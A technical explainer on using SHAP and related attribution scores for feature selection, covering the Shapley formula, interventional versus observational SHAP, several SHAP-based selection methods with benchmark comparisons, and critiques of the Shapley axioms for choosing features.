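# Choosing Model Inputs with SHAP and Other Attribution Scores: Overfitting, Instability and Hidden Bias

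## SHAP values and feature selection: the background

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a predictive model's output. It divides a single prediction, such as a patient's estimated risk of diabetes, among the model's features (its input variables, such as age or weight), giving each feature a number called its attribution. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) to explain finished models. Practitioners now also use it for feature selection, which means choosing a subset of the available features for the final model. They train a model on all the features, average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases, keep the highest-ranked features, and train again on those alone.

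Majyambere, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning* to develop a screening tool for Rwanda. They started with a public dataset of 520 people and 16 features, including age, gender, obesity and symptoms such as excessive thirst. At a workshop in June 2024, 18 nurses, doctors, data managers and policymakers asked for only ten features, because community health workers would have to enter the answers for everyone they screened. The team ranked the features by SHAP, kept the top ten and retrained all five of their models. Accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.2% for the nearest-neighbour model and from 74.0% to 76.9% for the boosted-tree model. The neural network, the best of the five with all 16 features, fell from 95.2% to 93.3%. The team wrote that only the neural network lost accuracy, but their tables show that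 the support vector machine and naive Bayes did too.

These changes are small. Every accuracy in the tables corresponds to a whole number of people out of 104, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the neural network's drop in accuracy amounts to two people. The team also ranked the features by the network's internal weights. That top ten shared eight features with the SHAP top ten but left out age, which came first in the SHAP ranking.

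People want short feature lists for different reasons. The Rwandan workshop wanted to save time, and a hospital may want to avoid a blood test. Statisticians worry about overfitting, because a model with many features and few cases can fit chance patterns in its training data that will not recur in new people, and every useless feature adds to that risk. Short lists also make a model easier to check and explain. Scientists may care little about the predictions and want the list itself, to help them choose genes or exposures for the next experiment. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science, with examples from biology, geoscience, medicine, psychiatry, physics and chemistry.

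### The Shapley value

The arithmetic under SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split the proceeds of a joint effort among unequal contributors. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Let $D$ be the set of all employees, $S$ any group of them, and $v(S)$ the profit that group makes. When employee $i$ joins $S$, profit changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to that group. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions over every group that lacks $i$:

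$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the group $S$ is already in the building when $i$ walks in, if everyone arrives in random order.

Now suppose the players are two features, age and excessive thirst, in a model that estimates diabetes risk. For one patient, the model's estimate is 10% with neither feature available, 30% with age alone, 20% with thirst alone and 60% with both. Age adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after thirst, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Thirst adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between the starting estimate of 10% and the final 60%. Together, the features add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects,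 and the formula gives each feature half of that surplus. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies his axioms, a short list of fairness conditions.

### From the game to the model

Lundberg and Lee treated features as the players and the model's prediction as the profit. A SHAP value is a feature's share of one prediction, and the SHAP values for a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the model's average prediction. An employee can stay at home, but a model trained on 16 features generally needs 16 numbers to produce any output, so somebody has to decide what a prediction "without age" means.

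The usual solution is to fill in the absent features with many possible values and average the resulting predictions. There are two common sources for those values. Interventional SHAP takes them from the overall distribution of the absent features, whatever the patient is like in other respects. Observational SHAP takes them from the distribution that goes with the patient's known features. For a model $f$, a case $x$ and a set $S$ of present features, with $\bar S$ for the absent ones, the two value functions are

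$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

SHAP values can be computed with an interventional or an observational formula, which some writers call marginal and conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational formula. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, they then simplified it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the interventional formula. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the interventional version is now more widely used.

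When features correlate, the two versions can give very different numbers. Suppose a model's output is a person's body mass index (BMI), in standard deviations from the average. Weight is in the dataset, but the model ignores it. BMI and weight follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the person is two standard deviations above average on both. Interventional SHAP gives BMI the full 2 and weight 0. In observational SHAP, adding weight first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, because heavy people tend to have a high BMI, while adding it after BMI changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives BMI $\tfrac12(2 + 0.2) = 1.1$ and weight $\tfrac12(1.8 + 0) = 0.9$, so weight gets nearly half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

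Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not BMI. Interventional SHAP gave BMI no credit, while observational SHAP gave it a visible amount. They did not regard this as an error. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model but the model relies on proxies (features that carry information about that characteristic), observational SHAP can expose the dependence.

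Researchers have long disagreed about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a very heavy person with a very low BMI, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and their experiments give this view reasonable support. Using data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. In a second experiment, they used expression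 data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because their sparse linear model had picked single genes out of correlated groups, and observational SHAP distributed the attribution across each group.

Either average requires background data, usually a sample of people from the training or test set. The choice of sample changes what the SHAP values mean. If the sample contains only older men, SHAP values explain why one older man's predicted risk differs from that of his peers, whereas if it represents the general population, much of the explanation may be his age.

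Calculating SHAP values exactly is impractical for most models, since 16 features already make 65,536 subsets. KernelSHAP estimates interventional values for any model by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees, which lets its interventional version compute exact values against a background sample. Its path-dependent version uses the number of training cases that followed each branch to approximate observational values.

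To get from single predictions to a ranking, analysts take the mean absolute SHAP value:

$$\overline{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

Mean absolute SHAP ignores the sign of each value because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. Averaging can rank a rare feature with a large effect below a common feature with a small one. For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Suppose a symptom adds 20 points to a linear risk score and one person in a hundred has it, while another adds 2 points and half the population has it. The rare symptom's mean absolute SHAP is about 0.4 and the common one's is 1, so the common symptom ranks well ahead, although the rare one adds ten times as many points for the people who have it.

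### Scores that divide up performance

SHAP describes how the model arrives at its output, whether or not that output is correct, and its formulas don't use the patient's actual outcome. Other scores measure how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, so calculating them requires the true outcomes.

Permutation importance is the simplest of them. It shuffles one feature's column, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's error rises. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) also measures importance by the model's error, but uses the Shapley formula. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the payoff of a group of features as the reduction in average error compared with a model that gives everyone the mean prediction. SAGE values therefore divide a model's predictive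 performance among its features, whereas SHAP values divide a prediction. SAGE has the same difficulty with absent features as SHAP, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that it too may credit features the model does not use, because they correlate with important ones.

A feature can affect a model's predictions without improving its performance at all. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees on 20 features of random noise to predict an outcome that was also noise, and the model overfitted. Mean absolute SHAP correctly showed which noise features the model relied on, and permutation importance on fresh data correctly showed that none of them helped.

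Performance-based scores can also mislead when features are correlated. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that subtracts one feature from an identical copy of itself, so that its prediction is always zero. The outcome is unrelated to either feature. Shuffling one copy stops the two from cancelling, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3 and gives an irrelevant feature an importance of 2. Leave-one-out retraining, which fits the model again without the feature, can make the opposite error. If two features are perfect copies and both predict well, removing either one doesn't hurt performance, so both look unimportant.

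Selection studies also often use gain (or impurity) importance and LIME. Gain importance, which is built into tree models, adds up how much the splits on a feature improved the fit during training, so it depends on how that particular model split the data. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple, usually linear, model to the complex model's behaviour near that case and using the simple model's coefficients as attributions.

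### Selecting features and testing the result

Textbooks divide feature selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods. A filter scores features against the outcome before the final model is trained, for instance by correlation. It takes little compute, but it can miss features that are only useful in combination. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither coin alone predicts the outcome, so a filter that looks at one feature at a time would discard both, although together they predict it perfectly. A wrapper trains models repeatedly and uses the results to choose which features to keep. An embedded method selects features during training, as when a penalised regression shrinks some coefficients to exactly zero. Keeping the top ten features by SHAP doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It needs a trained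 model, as a wrapper does, but in its simplest form it ranks and cuts the features once, like a filter, without trying other lists.

Real studies combine feature selection methods. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, predicted a drug-resistant infection in 2,195 surgical patients in intensive care. They first dropped one feature from each pair with a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, then used a wrapper that keeps a feature only if it scores higher than shuffled copies of itself. They ranked the remaining 19 features by SHAP. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 19-feature model scored 0.867, and models with only the top ten or top five features did about as well.

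Such figures are informative only if they come from held-out data, cases that played no part in any earlier step of building the model. Analysts usually fit the model on training data, use validation data to choose between versions (which settings, how many features), and measure the final choice once on test data. With few patients, a fixed validation set wastes data, so analysts use cross-validation instead. They split the training data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, score on the tenth, and rotate until each part has been used once for scoring. Nested cross-validation also repeats every choice, including the choice of features, inside each training portion, so that the part left out does not influence those choices.

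*An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death* applies this arrangement to intensive-care patients with traumatic brain injury. Starting from 17 features, the researchers removed the three with the lowest mean absolute SHAP in each round and rescored the model by ten-fold cross-validation on the training set. They planned to stop when the AUROC fell significantly or by more than 2%, and chose 11 features without using the test set. The dementia risk score *ITU-DESC* (2026) began with far more features, 7,977. Its developers set aside a tenth of the participants, ran a five-fold SHAP screen on the rest, and removed every feature that scored zero in all five folds before starting a slower wrapper.

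### Does the model use it, need it, or does it matter?

People consult an attribution score with at least three different questions in mind, and one feature can get a different answer to each.

The question *does this model use the feature?* concerns only one fitted function. A loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned her down is asking this question, as is an engineer looking for a bug. Interventional SHAP was designed to answer it. In the BMI example, it correctly gives weight a score of zero, because that model's output does not change with weight.

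Whether a retrained model would need a feature depends as much on the other features as on the feature itself. A model may rely entirely on BMI, but if weight and height are both in the data, a flexible enough model trained without BMI can reconstruct it and lose little. BMI is then a redundant feature, because it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on importance software, notes that the value a feature adds beyond the others is substantially harder to estimate than its simple association with the outcome. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to apply the Shapley formula to this problem, called the feature selection game, in which the payoff of each subset of features is the test performance of a model trained on that subset alone. This requires training a great many models,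 and it is a different calculation from the SHAP values that standard software produces from a single model.

When people ask whether a feature matters in the world, they may be asking about association (whether knowing the feature tells one something about the outcome) or cause (whether changing the feature would change the outcome). Excessive thirst is a strong predictor of diabetes, but relieving it doesn't prevent the disease. *InSpecLearn4SDL* (2025), a study that selects features for predicting the conductivity of polymers, uses SHAP to rank and select features "rather than to infer causality". In a search for relevant genes, even finding associations requires something other than a description of one model, because the model may have skipped the gene that affects the outcome in favour of a correlated neighbour.

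Ewald and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a doctor, who may ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease, whether measuring a particular one is strictly necessary for the best prediction, and whether some other set could replace it. They add that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association. The health workers in Rwanda had a question about need, because they wanted to know which answers they could stop collecting, but the SHAP ranking showed how a model that already had all 16 answers used them.

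## Methods that select features by SHAP score, and how they compare

The Rwandan team kept the top ten features in its SHAP ranking because the workshop had asked for ten questions. Most projects have no such target, and the scores rarely show a clear cut-off, because they shrink gradually down the list and even a useless feature seldom scores exactly zero. Several groups have therefore built methods that find the cut-off automatically. These methods differ in which cases they use to compute SHAP values, which matters because a model's SHAP values on its own training data reflect any chance patterns it has memorised.

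### Cutting the ranking once

The simplest method keeps the *k* features with the largest absolute SHAP values. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* (2025), which tests it against 13 others, gives a four-line algorithm that fits the model to all the features, computes the SHAP values, picks the top *k* features and returns them. The algorithm doesn't hold out any data, so the SHAP values come from the training data unless the analyst arranges otherwise.

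Analysts without a *k* in mind fall back on rules of thumb. Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, mention two: cut where the gap between neighbouring scores is largest, or keep the top 3% whenever there are more than 100 features. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, derive a threshold instead, though only for linear classifiers. In their game, a group of features earns the amount by which it lowers the training error. If $c$ is the error with no features at all, $n$ the number of features and $\phi_j$ the Shapley value of feature $j$, the method computes

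$$e_j = \frac{c}{n} - \phi_j$$

and keeps every feature with a negative $e_j$. In other words, a feature survives if it removes more than an equal share of the starting error. The rule needs no tuning. Its weakness is that it relies on training error, which an extra feature can never raise in this setting, so a useless feature can collect credit too.

A variant called Interaction Shapley Value is meant to avoid crediting a feature for its interactions with features that weren't selected. It trains one boosted-tree model (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and separates each feature's own effect from its interactions with every other feature. It first picks the feature with the largest effect of its own, then repeatedly adds the feature that contributes the most, counting its own effect and its interactions with the features already chosen. Its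 memory use grows with the square of the number of features, which can rule it out for text, where every word is a feature.

### Recursive elimination

Recursive elimination trains a model, drops the feature or features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP value, then retrains on the rest and recomputes the scores. Plechta (2025), in *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, applied this to random forests, which average many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the cases. The top ranks mostly stayed the same as features were removed, but the lower ones kept changing, so a single cutoff low in the original ranking would have relied on unstable ranks.

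The rule for when to stop removing features has to come from outside SHAP, like the limit on lost AUROC in the brain-injury study described earlier. Plechta used no such rule and removed features until one was left. She computed SHAP values on the training data and recorded accuracy at each stage on the same 20% test split. On manufacturing-defect data, accuracy stayed at 95.7% down to four of the 16 features, then fell to 92.9% with three and 83.0% with two. On company-bankruptcy data, accuracy was 96.7% with all 95 features, 97.0% with six and 96.5% with one. Training time fell from 993 seconds with all the features to 52 with six and 13 with one.

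The bankruptcy result is weaker than it looks. Few companies go bankrupt, so a model that predicts every company will stay solvent is nearly always right, and accuracy can't show whether the six-feature model still identifies the companies that fail. Selecting six features because that row had the best score would also mean using the test set to choose the number of features.

### Competing with noise

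Boruta, an older method built around random forests, sets the cut-off by comparing features with noise. It copies every feature, shuffles each copy to destroy its link with the outcome, and trains a forest on the originals and the copies. A feature gets a hit when its importance exceeds that of the best shuffled copy. After many rounds, a binomial test checks whether the feature has more hits than expected by chance. The test uses a 50% chance of a hit per round for a useless feature, which would therefore get 15 or more hits in 20 rounds about 2% of the time. BorutaShap keeps the procedure but takes its importance scores from TreeSHAP, so it works only with tree models.

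According to *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026), which uses a variant of Boruta, the method looks for every feature that is informative about the outcome, whereas the lasso (a penalised regression) and recursive elimination look for the smallest set that preserves accuracy. If BMI and weight both predict diabetes, Boruta should keep both, but the lasso may well keep only one.

Doubling the number of columns is expensive when there are thousands of them. Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Powershap*, add a single column of random numbers instead. Each iteration draws new random numbers, splits the data afresh, trains a model on 80% of the cases and computes mean absolute SHAP on the other 20%. After $I$ iterations, the method averages the random column's scores into one number, $\bar r$. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ in iteration $i$, the feature's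 p-value is the fraction of iterations in which it scored below the average noise:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\bar r > s_{ij}\bigr]$$

Powershap keeps features with a p-value below 0.01. It starts with ten iterations, uses the gap between the features and the noise to estimate how many a t-test would need to reach 99% power, and runs more if necessary.

These p-values are not proper error rates. After ten iterations, $p_j$ can only be a multiple of 0.1, so a feature passes if it beats the noise average all ten times. The usual correction adds one to both the count and the total. The smallest possible value would then be 1/11, about 0.09, and getting below 0.01 would take at least 100 iterations. Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is too lenient and keep it to save computing time.

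Madakkatel and Hyppönen point out another problem. Powershap computes its scores on the same 20% of cases used to decide when to stop training, so the model has already adapted to them. Their method, LLpowershap, trains on 70% of the cases, uses 10% to decide when to stop, and scores features on the remaining 20%, which are unseen. On their simulated data, noise features scored roughly 1.5 to 4 times lower on unseen cases than on training cases, while informative features showed no such drop.

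LLpowershap also explains a different quantity, the model's logistic loss, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. A feature that pushes predictions the wrong way therefore gets a bad score, whereas mean absolute SHAP counts a push in either direction as importance. The method adds five random columns with differently shaped distributions, takes the highest-scoring one in each iteration, and uses a Mann–Whitney test to check whether a real feature's scores tend to be higher. It handles only classification.

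### Regressing the outcome on SHAP values

A method called shap-select needs only one trained model. Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, train it on the training set, compute SHAP values on a separate validation set, and then fit a regression that predicts the true outcome $y$ from the SHAP values:

$$y_k = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr) + \varepsilon_k$$

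SHAP values add up to the model's prediction, so if the model were perfect, every coefficient $\beta_i$ would be 1. A negative coefficient means the feature tends to move predictions away from the truth, so shap-select drops features with negative coefficients, along with those whose coefficients are not significant at the 5% level. For yes-or-no outcomes, it uses logistic regression.

Two identical features would each look insignificant because either could replace the other. To avoid losing both, shap-select removes the feature with the lowest t-value, refits the regression, and repeats until no features remain. Once one duplicate is removed, the other is tested without it. The refits take little compute because the original model is not retrained.

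The repeated refitting weakens the significance tests. An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the feature before looking at the data, whereas shap-select picks features and tests them on the same validation cases. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, show how to correct for this. Their test measures how surprising a feature's score is given that the procedure selected it. The calculation is exact because their importance score is a quadratic function of the outcomes, so they can write the selection as quadratic inequalities. They derive the test for one kind of regression network with fixed basis functions, so it does not carry over directly to the boosted trees that most people use with SHAP.

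*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the Shapley formula's average over all orders of adding features with the minimum. A feature therefore counts only if it helps whatever else the model already has. In the paper's example, one feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. The ordinary Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, while the minimums are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only the third feature. The method relies on the assumption that a feature that adds nothing to a small group will add nothing to a larger one. The two coin flips from the previous section violate this assumption. Neither coin predicts anything alone, so both minimums are zero and MinShap would discard both.

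The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the user sets | When it stops | Models trained | Cases used for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top *k* | Number of features, or a threshold | After one cut | 1 | Often the training data |
| Recursive elimination | Features to drop per round, acceptable loss | When performance falls too far | 1 per round | Training data, in Plechta's study |
| BorutaShap | Number of rounds, significance level | When the test has settled every feature, or the rounds run out | 1 per round, on twice the columns | The analyst's choice |
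| Powershap | Nothing, by default | When it has enough iterations for 99% power | At least 10 | 20% that also decide when training stops |
| LLpowershap | Nothing, by default | As Powershap | At least 20 | 20% that the model has never seen |
| shap-select | Significance level | When the regression runs out of features | 1 | Validation set |

### SHAP against the model's own importance scores

Tree models produce gain or impurity importance as part of training, so SHAP is worth computing only if it works better. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature selection strategies*, compared the two on a public dataset of 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They used five kinds of tree model and kept the top 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 of 29 features. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events because it leaves out the many honest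 transactions that were correctly identified.

Of the 25 comparisons, 19 were ties. Built-in importance won five, four of them with the boosted-tree library CatBoost, and SHAP won one. The researchers concluded that built-in importance is better overall and that SHAP may not be worth its extra computing time on large datasets. At least some of the ties occurred because the two methods chose the same features. For extremely randomised trees, the two top-15 lists share 13 features, and the top-three and top-ten lists are the same for both methods, so two of the five comparisons for that model used identical feature sets.

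The team ranked the features on the whole dataset before splitting it for cross-validation, so the data in every test fold had already influenced which features were chosen. This may have inflated the scores, but it affected both rankings, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores. Selection is also easier than usual on this dataset because all but two of its original features are principal components, combinations of the raw variables that are uncorrelated by construction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well either ranking works with correlated features.

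Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, made a similar comparison on simulated data with known relevant features. Each dataset had 1,000 cases and a few relevant features among up to about 2,000 irrelevant ones. In one dataset, the positive cases formed a ring when plotted on two features. Impurity importance and TreeSHAP, both taken from the same random forest, found both features even among 2,048. A harder simulation included indirect and confounded associations, and only seven features causally affected the outcome. The top seven features by TreeSHAP contained 28.6% of these on average, against 21.4% for impurity importance.

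On 11 real datasets, the order reversed. The team ranked about twenty selection methods on each dataset by how well a model performed with the features each method chose. Impurity importance had the best average rank, 6.3, while TreeSHAP averaged 14.0. Ranks exaggerate the gap, because the underlying scores differed only slightly. The team kept a large share of the features (50,000 of 100,000 in one dataset), so a bad ranking could do little harm. For the five datasets from a feature selection competition, the team tested the selected features on the competition's separate validation set.

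Permutation importance, the other obvious alternative, performed about as well as a sampled version of the Shapley value on neural networks in the same benchmark. The Shapley version was by far the slowest attribution method, averaging more than three hours per dataset. *Strategic inputs* (2025) uses only two attribution methods, because many of its datasets have more than 20 features, which makes most methods nearly infeasible to compute. One is permutation importance, which by default averages the drop in performance over five shuffles of each feature and needs no retraining. The other is a Shapley-type score that saves time by considering only groups of features linked in a correlation graph.

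### SHAP against simple filters, mRMR and the lasso

Most filters look at one feature at a time. The F-test, for example, compares how much a feature's average differs between outcome groups with how much the feature varies within them. In Madakkatel and Hyppönen's simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, 15 of them informative, all four SHAP-based methods they tested found all 15, while the F-test and the chi-squared test found nine.

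The advantage shrank when many features mattered. With 250 informative features out of 500, LLpowershap found 201 and Powershap 214, against 165 for the chi-squared test and 147 for the F-test, but BorutaShap found only 66 and shapicant 85. BorutaShap requires a feature to beat the best of 500 shuffled copies, which is hard for a feature that contributes only a little. Shapicant instead shuffles the outcomes, retrains, and keeps the features whose SHAP values are higher with the true outcomes.

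Results on real data are less favourable to SHAP. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* used four datasets and measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. SHAP came first for spam detection on 33,716 emails with 137,481 distinct words, but mutual information, a filter that measures how much one variable reveals about another, did about as well, as did the model with all the words. SHAP was also among the best on 10,000 mass-spectrometry measurements from cancer patients and controls. On 500 documents in 15 genres, the chi-squared test was the best selection method, but no method beat using every word.

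The same benchmark included mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), a filter that favours features closely related to the outcome but not to each other. It finished slightly ahead of SHAP on the documents, and the two were about level on 351 radar signals with 34 features once each method had selected more than ten. SHAP took roughly as long as mRMR and about 100 times as long as the chi-squared test. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, but the four-line algorithm doesn't show whether features were ranked separately within each training fold, so selection leakage is possible. With thousands of features and only a few hundred cases, leakage could have raised the scores considerably.

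*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, leaves SHAP out. It tested 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets with five kinds of model and five list lengths. Selection ran inside the preprocessing pipeline of the software that trains the models, which should keep the test cases from influencing it. Random forest importance, mutual information, a single decision tree and the F-test took the top four places for predictive performance. The lasso and its relative the elastic net also did well. None of the SHAP benchmarks above includes the ordinary lasso, so whether SHAP beats it on real data remains open.

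*SelectArena* weakens one argument for SHAP over filters, that filters must do worse because they ignore interactions between features. Two filters that score each feature separately finished in the top four, and both were better than the tree-based methods at rejecting added columns of random noise. In real data, features that matter only in combination with others may be rare, or the models may be unable to exploit them.

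Methods that search for the best subset of features by repeated retraining did badly. Each run was limited to an hour, and one method ran out of time in up to 47% of runs, after which the software filled the list with random features. The poor results therefore reflect the time limit and the computer used more than the quality of the methods.

### What the more elaborate methods add

Kraev and colleagues tested shap-select on the same fraud data, with 60% of the transactions for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Accuracy was above 99.9% for every method because fraud is so rare. Multiplied out over the roughly 57,000 test transactions, the accuracies correspond to these numbers of mistakes:

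| Method | Features kept | F1 | Mistakes | Selection time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 21 | 96 |
| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 23 | 22 |
| Top 15 by SHAP | 15 | 0.869 | 23 | 7 |
| Filter of the mRMR type | 30 | 0.859 | 25 | 109 |
| No selection | 30 | 0.859 | 25 | 2 |
| Recursive elimination | 15 | 0.857 | 25 | 13 |

The whole range is four transactions. Kraev and colleagues write that shap-select had the best test performance, although Boruta did better on both metrics in their results. In their experiment, which used one split of one dataset, six features predicted fraud about as well as 30, and finding those six required training only one model.

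Verhaeghe and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, selecting features on three quarters of the cases and testing on the rest. Powershap matched or beat the other methods on every dataset and was the fastest of those that train models. On a digit recognition dataset with 784 features, Powershap took three minutes and BorutaShap took five. Forward selection, which adds one feature at a time and retrains for every candidate, took 19 hours. But a model with all 784 features did as well or better on that dataset's test set. The paper also reports cross-validation scores, which are too optimistic because they come from the same cases used to select the features.

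Madakkatel and Hyppönen reused that dataset and found that the number of features selected depended heavily on the method. BorutaShap kept 15, Powershap 43, LLpowershap 123 and the chi-squared test 628. Powershap had kept 105 in the earlier study, which ran it with a different boosted-tree library. LLpowershap's main advantage over Powershap was that it selected fewer noise features. In simulations with 500 features and 5,000 cases, it selected 0.9 noise features on average, compared with 3.9 for Powershap. BorutaShap selected almost none, but it misses more of the real features.

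### The case for selecting by SHAP

The case for SHAP is strongest against filters that score one feature at a time. SHAP can detect nonlinear effects and interactions, and the simpler SHAP selection methods need only one trained model, while forward selection may need thousands. The ring experiment and the simulations with few informative features support this case. But random forest importance has the same strengths and takes no extra computation once the forest is trained, so these strengths aren't evidence that SHAP is the better of the two.

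SHAP does have some advantages over built-in importance. It works with any kind of model, whereas impurity importance exists only for trees. It can also score features on held-out cases, while impurity importance comes from the training data. And it doesn't need outcomes. Hancock, Khoshgoftaar and Liang (2025), in *A problem-agnostic approach to feature selection and analysis using SHAP*, applied it to the fraud data in a scenario with no fraud labels, which a ranking based on predictive error would have required.

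These methods all depend on the model having found the pattern. Passemiers and colleagues' simulations included a version of the coin-flip problem, in which the outcome depends on whether two features fall on opposite sides of their midpoints. Random forests did comparatively badly because splitting on either feature alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so the tree-building algorithm has no basis for choosing it over an irrelevant one. TreeSHAP explains the forest, so it can't recover a pair of features that the forest missed.

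A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared boosted trees with two neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables, using simulated data with known answers. The networks were clearly better at identifying features that individually predict the outcome, with F1 scores averaging 0.13 to 0.17 higher when there were 50 features. For Shapley importance, many of the differences were close to zero.

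## Why a ranking by credit can miss the best set of features

Even a perfectly trained model can produce a SHAP ranking whose top features are not the best ones to keep. The Shapley formula divides credit among all the model's features, while feature selection means choosing a group of them. A feature can receive a lot of credit and still be unnecessary, or receive little and be essential.

### What the axioms require

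Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the Shapley value of player $i$ under payoffs $v$, where an empty group earns nothing.

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of the full group, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(D)$.
- **Symmetry:** if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither player, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
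- **Null player:** if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every group $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- **Additivity:** if two games with payoffs $v$ and $w$ are combined into one, the values add: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

The Shapley axioms are sensible rules for sharing out money. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms do not guarantee a good choice of features and sometimes work against it. They worry that calling the axioms "favourable and fair" encourages "magical thinking".

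By the efficiency property, Shapley values add up to the payoff of the full feature set, but people select features because they expect a smaller set to do as well or better. If useless features lower a model's accuracy on new cases, the values add up to less than the payoff of the best subset. By the symmetry property, two identical features get the same score, although the best set needs only one of them.

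The null-player axiom causes the most trouble because it guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that adds nothing to any group. A redundant feature adds nothing once certain others are present, but it may add a lot to a small group that lacks them, and the Shapley value includes those contributions in its average. Each group size carries the same total weight, so with 20 features, what a feature adds on its own counts as much as what it adds to the other 19.

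Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to additivity, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each centred on zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is far larger than the rest. Equal shares don't help someone who wants to know which input to change, but they matter less for selection, because computing the product requires every feature.

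Their argument about duplicates matters more here. In the diabetes example from the background section, the estimated risk was 10% with no features, 30% with age, 20% with thirst and 60% with both. The Shapley values were 30 points for age and 20 for thirst. If we add a second question about thirst that everyone answers exactly as they answered the first, observational SHAP gives age 33.3 points and each thirst question 8.3. The patient, the prediction and the information have not changed, but the total credit for thirst has fallen from 20 points to 16.7 and is split between two questions. Another feature worth 10 points would now rank above both thirst questions.

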